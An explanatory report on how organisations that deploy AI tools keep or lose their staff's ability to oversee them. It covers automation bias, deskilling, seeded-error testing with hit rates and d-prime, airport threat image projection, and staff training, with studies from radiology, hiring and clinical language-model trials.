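# How organisations that deploy AI build or lose their staff's capacity to evaluate it

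## What staff are asked to evaluate, and what they need for it

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. Organisations that use AI mostly give this job to their own staff. Whether staff can do it depends on the training, time, information and authority the organisation gives them, and on whether they keep up their skills once the system does much of the work. Engineers and psychologists were already describing this problem in chemical plants and on flight decks by the early 1980s, and it now also concerns hospitals, welfare offices and software teams.

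### A tool that looks for bleeding on head scans

Medica, a British company whose radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals, has used a tool named qER since the end of 2020 to check CT scans, which are cross-sectional X-ray images, for bleeding inside the skull. The software computes a probability of bleeding for each scan. If the probability is above a threshold, it marks the scan as a priority in the radiologist's worklist and adds an image with the suspected bleed outlined. The radiologist then reads the scan and writes the report.

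Qure.ai developed qER and is therefore the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market. Medica is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. (A company that builds a system for its own use is both.) The radiologist who writes the report is a reviewer, a member of staff who checks individual outputs. Checking outputs one at a time is called case-level review. Here the reviewer also does the underlying task. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe the same double role in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, where a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool may also be the person who catches its mistakes.

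Medica also carries out system-level evaluation, which means testing how a system performs over many cases, before or during use. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) describes how 30 experienced radiologists reviewed 1,315 randomly chosen scans from 44 hospitals. The auditors looked at each scan before they opened the original report and the AI's image. They found bleeding on 112 scans. The tool caught 96 of these, missed 16, and raised 69 alerts where there was no bleed.

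A radiologist who sees one false alert learns only that the tool erred once. The auditors could see that about four in ten alerts were false, that head movement caused 21 of the 69 false alerts, and that most of the missed bleeds were small ones in the narrow space around the brain. A reviewer can use these patterns when checking the next scan. Qure.ai provides some of this information in advance by warning that movement, metal implants and earlier surgery can cause the software to make errors.

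Many deployers have no such audit. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiology tools commonly go unmonitored after deployment, which leaves each user alone to tell good outputs from bad ones. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of shared monitoring, describes the monitoring that does take place as frequently manual, reactive and ad hoc.

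Even the analysis of Medica's audit assessed only the tool. Auditors raised a discrepancy when they disagreed with the original radiologist's report, but Pettet and colleagues excluded those disagreements. Their figures therefore don't show how often the reporting radiologists accepted a false alert or found a bleed that the tool had missed.

### Evaluation capacity

Evaluation capacity is the ability of an organisation's staff to detect specified faults in time and have them acted on. The faults must be specified because someone who can detect one may miss another. A radiologist who would never miss a large bleed may miss a tiny one, and an excellent reader of scans may have no way to notice that the tool has become less accurate over the past year. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) studies a narrower ability, detecting a specified error when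 the usual automated checker is unavailable. It observes that including reviewers in a process diagram does not establish that anyone has this ability.

Someone has to notice the fault, judge it correctly, have the power to act, and act soon enough. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 American radiologists who used a different bleed detector, and it illustrates how each of these can fail. On noticing, 6% admitted to looking less closely at a scan once the tool had passed it as clear. Judgement was a more common problem, with 31% agreeing that frequent false alerts made them second-guess their own decisions. On the power to act, 32% felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the tool. On timing, seven comments were complaints that the AI's output was late or missing when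 the radiologist was dictating the report. The survey covers opinions in one practice, and people are poor at reporting their own inattention, so the 6% may be too low.

Evaluation may also fall to several people. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects a single report, a clinical safety officer sees a pattern across many, and a governance committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients. If the radiologist's corrections never reach the safety officer, the organisation can fail even when each of them is competent.

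### Four conditions, and who controls them

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, as the EU's AI Act does. From this they derive four conditions for the person overseeing a system: causal power, epistemic access (enough relevant knowledge), self-control and fitting intentions. Oversight is effective if and only if the person meets all four to the degree that the setting requires. On their account, someone who meets the first three is morally responsible for the outcome. A reviewer who lacks any of those three is not morally responsible for a failure, even if their employer has assigned them that responsibility in the job description.

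Causal power means that the person can change the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the admissions officer can disregard the ranking and report the problem to the provider. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an office where nobody considers the reviewer's objections. An organisation gives staff causal power when it builds an override into the software and the role, and takes it away when the actual decision is made elsewhere. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator that used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. Ofqual set up an external advisory group but gave it no power to change how the algorithm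 worked in practice.

To act well, staff need to know enough about what the system is doing, how it may fail, what they can do about it and what will happen as a result. This knowledge is called epistemic access. Organisations provide it through training and documentation, and by appointing people who know the field. Courts and police in the Basque Country adopted a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner, but judges and officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores. Even well-trained reviewers cannot use what they know if they have only a few seconds per case. The order of work also matters, because people who see the system's answer before forming their own tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it.

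Self-control depends partly on the reviewer, who will lack it without sleep, and partly on the job. Sterz and colleagues define it as the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through, which requires sustained attention. A job can make that impossible, as in their example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that any normal mind would wander. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. American accident investigators blamed the distraction and also found that Uber's arrangements did too little to detect or prevent it. Managers control shift lengths, staffing and the variety of tasks.

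A person with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to the people it affects. Targets do much to weaken these intentions. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued automated welfare debt notices between 2016 and 2019, staff could in theory override the system and understood it well enough to do so. But management rewarded the volume of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. Requiring reviewers to justify every override in writing may make them think harder, or it may teach them that agreeing with the system is easier.

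Real cases can fall under several of these headings at once. Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to decide how much support each unemployed person would get, and advisers had the formal right to change its result. But according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. A better interface would have solved little of this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that oversight is a problem of organisational design before it is one of interface design.

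### Bainbridge's ironies

An organisation can meet all these conditions when it installs a system but no longer meet them some years later. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, writing mainly about industrial process plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the automatic controls and take over when they fail.

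Taking over requires skill, and the automation has removed the daily work that maintained it. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. By then something is already wrong, and the job demands more skill than usual. Diagnosis suffers in a similar way, because operators develop the knowledge they need to handle unfamiliar situations by using it and seeing the results. They don't retain classroom teaching without practice. The first automated plants ran well partly because the people monitoring them had once controlled the process by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have that experience.

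Watching an automated system is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Asking them to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, Bainbridge called monitoring the computer "an impossible task" because the plant installed it to make certain decisions faster and better than the operator can. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is making them correctly and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

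Her last irony is that the most reliable systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the largest investment in training. Few organisations budget that way, and complacency need not be the reason. In Gan and Gan's economic model, an organisation that fully foresees the loss of skill may still cut practice as its automated checker improves.

How much of this applies to an AI tool depends on which work the tool takes away. Medica's radiologists still read the scans themselves, so they get practice. If the company stopped asking people to read the scans that qER passes as clear, the radiologists would soon see few normal scans, and Bainbridge's argument would apply to them much more strongly. Someone who reviews documents also has minutes or days to respond, while a plant operator may have only seconds. The extra time makes a sudden takeover less dangerous, but it does not stop knowledge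 from fading. Bainbridge argued from a small number of operator studies and did not measure how fast the loss occurs. Researchers in aviation and medicine have since tried to measure it.

### Deferring, losing track, losing the skill

Suppose a radiologist signs off a scan on which the AI tool missed a bleed. The radiologist may have been able to see the bleed but relied on the tool instead. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem it did not flag. Or the radiologist may have had the skill to spot the bleed but not known the current situation, having been away from the case, not read the notes and not learned that the patient had fallen that morning. Or years of reading with the tool may have left the radiologist unable to recognise a bleed of that kind, which is deskilling.

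*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists over-reliance, reduced awareness of the situation and deskilling as separate harms, and Gan and Gan insist on the same distinction. People confuse the three because they all leave the same record, a wrong output that a reviewer approved.

The remedies differ, however, and only someone who has lost the skill needs retraining. More practice will do little for a radiologist who can already find the bleed but defers to the AI because of a crowded worklist. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, links complacency to other tasks competing with the automated one for a person's attention, so a lighter workload may help more than a course. Someone who has lost track of what is happening needs time to catch up. Bainbridge noted that manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30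 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

An unaided test, in which staff do the same task with the AI switched off, distinguishes some of these cases. The radiologist who was deferring to the AI will do well on it, while the one who has lost the skill will do badly even with plenty of time and the full notes. Results collected while the tool is running cannot show whether staff have kept the skill because, as Gan and Gan point out, people may perform better with a tool and learn less from the work.

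### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and override rate

The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues are hard to use as a checklist because they require "sufficient" knowledge without specifying how much that is in a particular workplace. A deployer can provide a course, a manual and an override button, but it won't know whether its reviewers catch errors unless it counts how many they catch.

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly flags. Take 1,000 outputs of which 20 are wrong, and a reviewer with a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

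| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Correct outputs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Ten errors get through. Of the 59 flags, 49 are mistaken even though the false-alarm rate is only 5%, because correct outputs far outnumber incorrect ones.

These rates describe the reviewer and are easy to confuse with rates for the tool. In Medica's audit, qER found 96 of 112 bleeds, or 86%, which is the software's rate. The software was wrong on 85 scans (16 missed bleeds and 69 false alerts). The radiologists' hit rate would be the share of those 85 errors that they corrected.

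Both rates are necessary because a reviewer can raise the hit rate just by becoming more suspicious. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to separate sensitivity, which is how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily that person reports an error on given evidence. In Gan and Gan's model, when reviewers who have lost their automated checker are allowed to raise their false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%, detection rises from 21.5% to 50.6% with no gain in skill. Among the 1,000 outputs above, reviewers would then flag 196 correct outputs instead of 49, and somebody would have to check those again.

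The easiest measure for organisations to record is the override rate, the share of all outputs that reviewers change or reject. The reviewer in the table has an override rate of 5.9% if they change everything flagged. A reviewer who catches none of the 20 errors and wrongly changes 59 correct outputs has the same rate, as does one who catches all 20 and wrongly changes 39. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS sees this as a reason to ask whether officers were exercising their own judgement. That is a fair question, but the 95% figure doesn't show whether they were. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that a high override rate isn't reassuring in itself either, and recommends that organisations also review individual cases.

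The override rate can miss disagreement altogether. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found staff in the Polish job centres who were critical of the algorithm but seldom corrected it openly, and instead worked around it in ways that left no visible correction. A hit rate is harder to obtain than an override rate because somebody has to know which outputs were wrong, either from a later audit or because the organisation planted the errors.

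## How many AI errors reviewers catch, and how to measure it

In several experiments, researchers gave professionals an AI tool with little more than a short explanation of it, then counted how often the professionals followed its bad advice. Employers usually cannot measure this, but the researchers could because they knew which advice was bad.

### Biased advice on hiring and lending

The largest of these experiments comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether human oversight stops a discriminatory tool from producing discriminatory decisions. To find applicants whose performance they could measure, they gave 528 people in Italy and Germany two tasks in February 2023. Participants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, and those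 who did many sums counted as good hires. They also played a game in which they received a loan of 100 units, turned it into 300 and chose how much to give back, and those who gave back a lot counted as good borrowers.

The team then trained AI tools to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" tool used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" tool left out gender and nationality. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries each made 12 choices between two applicants. The generic tool was available to 477 of the professionals and the fair one to 474, while 460 had no AI. The tools graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic they used, so professionals with the generic tool could see that it gave men a better grade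 for gender. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, adds that the researchers warned users of the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals still followed it as often as others followed the fair tool, and they rated the two tools as equally fair. But they followed neither tool much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

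The conference paper concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice even when it is good. A reader of the EU Policy Lab's short news item, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), could easily mistake this for automation bias, because the item reports that overseers were just as likely to follow either kind of AI but doesn't mention how rarely they followed either.

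Their scepticism did not stop the generic tool from shifting choices against Italian applicants. The effect on women is less certain because the team's accounts differ. According to the conference paper, the generic tool turned a bias against men into a bias against women, but the detailed results in the full report show only that the bias against men shrank.

Nor did the tools improve the choices:

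| | No AI | With the generic tool | Always following the generic tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Correct sums by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

The last column probably overstates the tool's performance somewhat, since the team did not test it on a separate group of applicants. Even so, the tool was fairly accurate, and people who used it did about as well as people without it. The EDPS calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and this oversight did not meet that standard.

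### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

Professionals who chose applicants without AI did no better than chance, so they had little skill for the AI to impair. Radiologists can read scans competently on their own, so experiments with them show more clearly how bad advice affects skilled people.

The standard example is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a common scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The suggestions were all right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures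 were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

These percentages only approximate a hit rate, because a radiologist who noticed that the suggestion was wrong but then picked another wrong category counts as a failure. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the results don't show how many of the 12 mammograms the same radiologists would have rated correctly without one. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI support for diagnosis, points out that real tools err far less often than in 12 of 40 cases. The experiment established that wrong suggestions can sway even very experienced radiologists, but it can't show how many errors go uncaught in a breast clinic.

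In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, but an employer would want this comparison because it separates errors that staff cannot see from errors that they overlook because of the tool.

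False alarms from a tool can also mislead people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak bulges in brain arteries, once with AI marks and once without. Where the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, compared with 63.3% when they read the same scans without AI. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63.3% both times. This suggests that experience offers more protection than the mammogram study indicated, though nine readers are too few to be sure. Both groups also made many mistakes without AI.

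### Trials with language models

A language model's written argument can be harder to check than a mark on a scan. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Half had access to GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%. Because the trial was small, the true benefit could have been as much as 8 percentage points, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later GPT-4 trial in which physicians improved modestly when they received the patient's information in stages.

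In another trial in Sánchez's review, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases and could consult a language model. For half the group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the model's suggestions on three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than colleagues who saw the unaltered suggestions. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped.

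People can do worse with wrong AI advice than with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, who were less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they worked without it.

Sánchez suggests why the physicians gained so little from a model that outscored them. Checking a flagged spot on an image takes a quick look, but checking a diagnosis requires much the same reasoning as making one. People who could not reach the right diagnosis themselves may not recognise it when the model gives it. No trial has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a better model would give bad advice less often, but that advice would be no easier to recognise.

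### Planting errors in a test

An organisation can run a similar experiment on its own staff. Gan and Gan recommend first specifying the error staff must find, the deadline for finding it, and the information they will have. For example, a team that reviews software changes with the help of an automated checker could test whether staff find "a change that lets one customer see another's records" before release, since "security problems" is too broad to score.

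Next, the organisation needs cases with known answers. The best are errors the AI tool actually made and someone independent of the reviewers has confirmed, but a good tool makes few of these. The organisation can add seeded errors by taking a change that others have already verified and putting a known fault in it. Software testers have done this since the 1970s to find out how good their tests are.

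The set must also contain changes with no fault, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. These clean cases need checking as carefully as the faulty ones. If one contains an undiscovered fault, a reviewer who catches it would be scored as raising a false alarm.

The same reviewers then work through some cases with the checker on and others with it off, which is the unaided test. They should not see the same case twice, since they may remember it, and the two sets should be equally difficult. If the organisation wants to know how staff would cope when the checker fails, the unaided cases should resemble the work they would face then. That work may involve unfamiliar code, since a checker may fail because the work has changed. Gan and Gan also advise running the checker alone on the same cases, to get separate results for the people, the tool and the two together.

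Half the cases in a test of reviewers might contain errors, compared with perhaps one in fifty in daily work, and this difference affects the hit rate (the share of errors that reviewers catch). Studies of baggage screening have found that people detect fewer targets when targets are rare, largely because they become less willing to report one. A score that separates reviewers' willingness to report an error from their ability to spot one is therefore more useful than the hit rate alone.

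### The sensitivity index

The usual score is the sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Suppose that every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs tend to arouse more than correct ones, but suspicion varies within each group, so the two groups' bell curves overlap. The index is the distance between the centres of these curves, in standard deviations. At zero, the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The function z converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve below which that percentage of the curve lies, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645.

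In Gan and Gan's example of a simulated organisation, staff have a false-alarm rate of 5%. They catch 50.0% of errors without the checker and 91.1% with it.

- Without the checker, d′ = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645.
- With the checker, d′ = 1.348 − (−1.645) = 2.993.

If the same staff accepted a false-alarm rate of 20%, they would catch 78.9% of errors without the checker, but d′ would still be 1.645.

When two sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their d′ values add up to the square of the combined d′, so squaring can separate the people's contribution from the checking tool's. The people alone have a d′ of 1.645, which squares to 2.71. With the tool, d′ is 2.993, which squares to 8.96. The difference, 6.25, is the tool's contribution. Someone without specialist training would contribute 0.25 of the people's 2.71, which leaves 2.46 for specialist skill.

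Subtracting the hit rates would give a less useful answer. It would show the checker adding only 41 percentage points, because the staff would have found many of the same errors anyway. A checker with a squared index of 6.25 would catch about 80% of errors by itself at the same false-alarm rate.

Running the checker alone provides a test for automation bias. If its squared index is 6.25 but it raises the reviewers' squared index by only 3, they are losing about half of its potential benefit. They may be deferring to it when they know better or ignoring it when it is right, or their evidence may overlap with the checker's. A checker that reports only pass or fail will also cause some shortfall, because reviewers can't see its confidence level. The Joint Research Centre experiment did not report d′, but it made the same three comparisons and found that people gained almost nothing from a tool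 that outperformed them.

These calculations assume that reviewers' suspicion varies as much for wrong outputs as for correct ones. Organisations can check this by looking at results at several levels of suspicion, and can use other indices if the assumption fails.

### How many cases a test needs

With 100 error cases and 100 clean ones, the estimate of d′ in Gan and Gan's example has a standard error of about 0.25, which gives a 95% range of roughly 1.15 to 2.14. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, that means catching anywhere from 31% to 69% of errors.

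Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases. A reviewer with a 5% false-alarm rate would average five false alarms in 100 clean cases, but could easily raise two or eight by chance. The difference between those two results moves d′ by about 0.65. Increasing the clean cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16, and clean cases are usually easy to find, so adding more is the obvious way to improve the test. Very small tests can fail to give a usable estimate. With 20 clean cases, a reviewer whose true rate is 5% has a better than one-in-three chance of raising no false alarms, in which case the formula gives an infinite d′.

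A test of 200 cases is still large enough to reveal a serious weakness. The staff in the example have a squared index of 2.71, and they would need 8.56 to catch 90% of errors without the checker at the same false-alarm rate. The standard error is about 0.8, so the test can clearly distinguish the two values. It could not detect the gradual loss of skill from one period to the next, which amounts to 0.37 in Gan and Gan's model. To detect that loss, an organisation needs longer intervals between tests, more cases or combined results from many reviewers.

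### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports have planted errors in live work for decades. Security officers who screen baggage almost never see a real bomb, so many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Typically, 1% to 4% of bags get a fake item. When an officer flags a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, the officer has to inspect the bag again without the fake item, in case it contains a real one. Under EU rules, officers whose hit rate falls below a threshold need extra training.

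Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projections that 728 officers saw over four years at one European airport. To test whether the scores measured real differences between officers, they split each officer's results into two halves and compared them. A reliability of 1 would mean that luck played no part in the differences. About 100 projections per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups, but decisions about individuals call for at least 0.8.

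In the first six months, an officer needed 159 projections for a reliability of 0.8. In the last six months, an officer needed 324, and 82% of officers did not reach that number. The average hit rate had risen above 90%, so nearly everyone scored well and the test no longer distinguished strong officers from weaker ones. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

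They also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But officers found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than on projections. An officer who finds 90% of projected items may therefore find a smaller share of real ones.

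The airport system had no set of bags known to be clean. It recorded how many ordinary bags officers rejected, but many of the rejected bags contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray, so the researchers could not calculate a false-alarm rate or d′. Systems that show a complete stored image of a bag, with or without a threat inside, can avoid this problem.

Few users of AI have this many cases. A reviewer who handles 50 outputs a day, 2% of them with planted errors, sees one planted error a day and needs about five months to reach 100. Scoring the team makes more sense for most organisations. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) likewise recommended combining data before judging anyone, and using a large and representative collection of fake threats.

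### What planted errors miss

The fake threats projected into X-ray images to test baggage screeners can be recognisable as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 projected images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for closed bags. Officers who recognise a projection by its flaws get credit for a skill that won't help them find a real bomb, and they may start searching for flaws instead of weapons.

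The same could happen with AI outputs. If a manager changes a number in an AI-written summary, the rest of the text may contradict it, and an attentive reader will notice. When a language model gets the number wrong itself, it may write further sentences that agree with the wrong number. The tool's own past errors therefore make better seeded errors, if somebody has kept them. Reviewers will come to recognise these too if they see them repeatedly. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but the researchers still could not tell how much of the rise in scores came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images.

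Past errors are a limited test because someone has already found them. Seeding measures only how well reviewers detect the kinds of fault the organisation thought to plant. Airports partly address this with covert tests, whose planners choose their own items and hiding places. Someone outside the team that runs the AI tool could similarly choose errors and plant them in its outputs.

Some faults can't be seen in any single case. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez notes that no one had recognised this while the model was in routine use. Seeding errors in individual patient records would not have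 revealed the problem either, because it could be found only by evaluating the system as a whole.

An organisation that plants errors in live work, such as benefit decisions or medical reports, also has to withdraw every one, including those the reviewer approved, before it reaches anybody. The airport system, for example, removes the fake bomb before the officer makes a final decision about the bag.

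### Reading an override rate

Seeding takes effort, so organisations may be tempted to rely on the override rate instead. But reviewers with very different hit rates can have the same override rate, and the tool's own accuracy affects it as well. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, then

override rate = p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Suppose that reviewers changed 7.7% of outputs last year and 5.9% this year. The table gives two possible explanations, for every 1,000 outputs:

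| | Wrong outputs | Errors caught | Correct outputs changed | Override rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 60 | 30 | 47 | 7.7% | 30 |
| This year, if the tool improved | 20 | 10 | 49 | 5.9% | 10 |
| This year, if reviewers paid less attention | 60 | 18 | 41 | 5.9% | 42 |

A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell the two explanations apart, although four times as many errors reach customers or patients in one case as in the other. A low rate can mean that the tool is excellent or that the reviewer approves everything. Setting a minimum rate would not solve this, because reviewers can meet it by changing correct outputs.

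High override rates are just as ambiguous. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals went against the tools' clearest recommendations about 45% of the time. They rejected fair advice as often as discriminatory advice, and their choices were no better than those of colleagues without AI. On a dashboard, the override rate alone would have looked like vigorous independent judgement. In interviews afterwards, some told Gaudeul and colleagues that they lacked feedback on whether their decisions had been right, so they could not learn which overrides were mistakes.

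Override rates may still be useful as a warning. Sánchez proposes studying them as a safety indicator alongside tests of unaided skill, and notes that nobody has yet validated this. If the rate changes suddenly, or one reviewer's rate differs sharply from that of colleagues with similar cases, that is a good reason to run a seeded test to find out which row of the table applies.

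## Training staff to find errors

When a test shows that reviewers miss errors, organisations usually send them on a course. Courses on AI tend to combine knowledge of the subject matter, knowledge of how the particular system fails, and practice at rejecting its output, but a person can have any one of these without the others. For example, a lawyer who checks AI-written summaries of contracts knows contract law but may not know that the tool tends to leave out conditions that appear only in an annex. Even a lawyer who knows about these omissions may approve a bad summary after approving 200 good ones in a row.

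A lawyer who checks an AI tool's contract summaries needs little teaching about contracts, but does need to learn the tool's weaknesses and practise rejecting its summaries. A clerk without legal training who checks the same summaries must first learn some contract law, or follow a rule for passing doubtful ones to a lawyer. Telling the clerk that the tool omits conditions won't help much if the clerk can't recognise an important condition. An analyst who tracks errors across thousands of summaries must know how the tool fails and how to read the statistics, but seldom has to reject a single summary. Gaube and colleagues divide the work in a similar way: developers check technical performance against benchmarks, and domain experts judge individual outputs. Anyone who has to take over when a system fails needs all of this knowledge and practice, and must also be able to do the job by hand.

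### Knowing the subject and knowing the system

Subject knowledge partly protects staff from being misled by wrong suggestions. In the mammogram experiment, such suggestions swayed even the very experienced radiologists, though less than their junior colleagues. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a simulation in which 20 radiology residents judged written breast-imaging cases. The odds of automation bias were about 90% lower among residents at the higher of two training levels, though with only 20 participants the true effect could be much smaller.

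*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared the decisions that tutors and people recruited online made about tutoring. When the AI showed only a label and it was wrong, tutors gave wrong answers 66% of the time and the online recruits 75.5%. When the AI gave written reasoning without highlighting the relevant passages, the tutors had no significant advantage.

Subject knowledge takes years to acquire, so employers mostly hire people who already have it. Teaching staff a system's weaknesses is much faster. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of introducing people to an AI partner before a fast-paced surveillance task. The most valuable information was how the AI made its decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than the person. People who had an introduction developed sophisticated strategies sooner than a control group. Those who learned by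 trying the AI out inferred much of the same information, but they reported a weaker understanding of its internal processes and were more willing to take risks. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation, structured on-the-job training and free exploration.

This kind of teaching works best when it is specific. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model gave wrong advice to physicians who had been right on their own, they kept their answer 92% of the time if the advice had no supporting citation and 35% of the time if it had one. Cited and uncited answers may have differed in other ways, which could explain part of this gap. Even so, teaching these physicians to open the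 citation and check whether it supports the answer is more useful than telling them that AI can make mistakes.

### Warnings and practice

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in either novices or experts, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. However, in earlier experiments that Manzey helped conduct, a particular kind of training reduced both problems. These findings are compatible because training can make an error rarer without preventing it.

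Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed during training, raising no alarm for two of the ten faults. The experimenter told these students which faults they had detected.

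All the students then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly and raised no alarm for the tenth. Among students who had only received the warning, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. When the aid failed to report another fault later in the session, 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others missed it. The warned students had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in practice. Such practice lets an employer's staff experience their first failure where it can do no harm.

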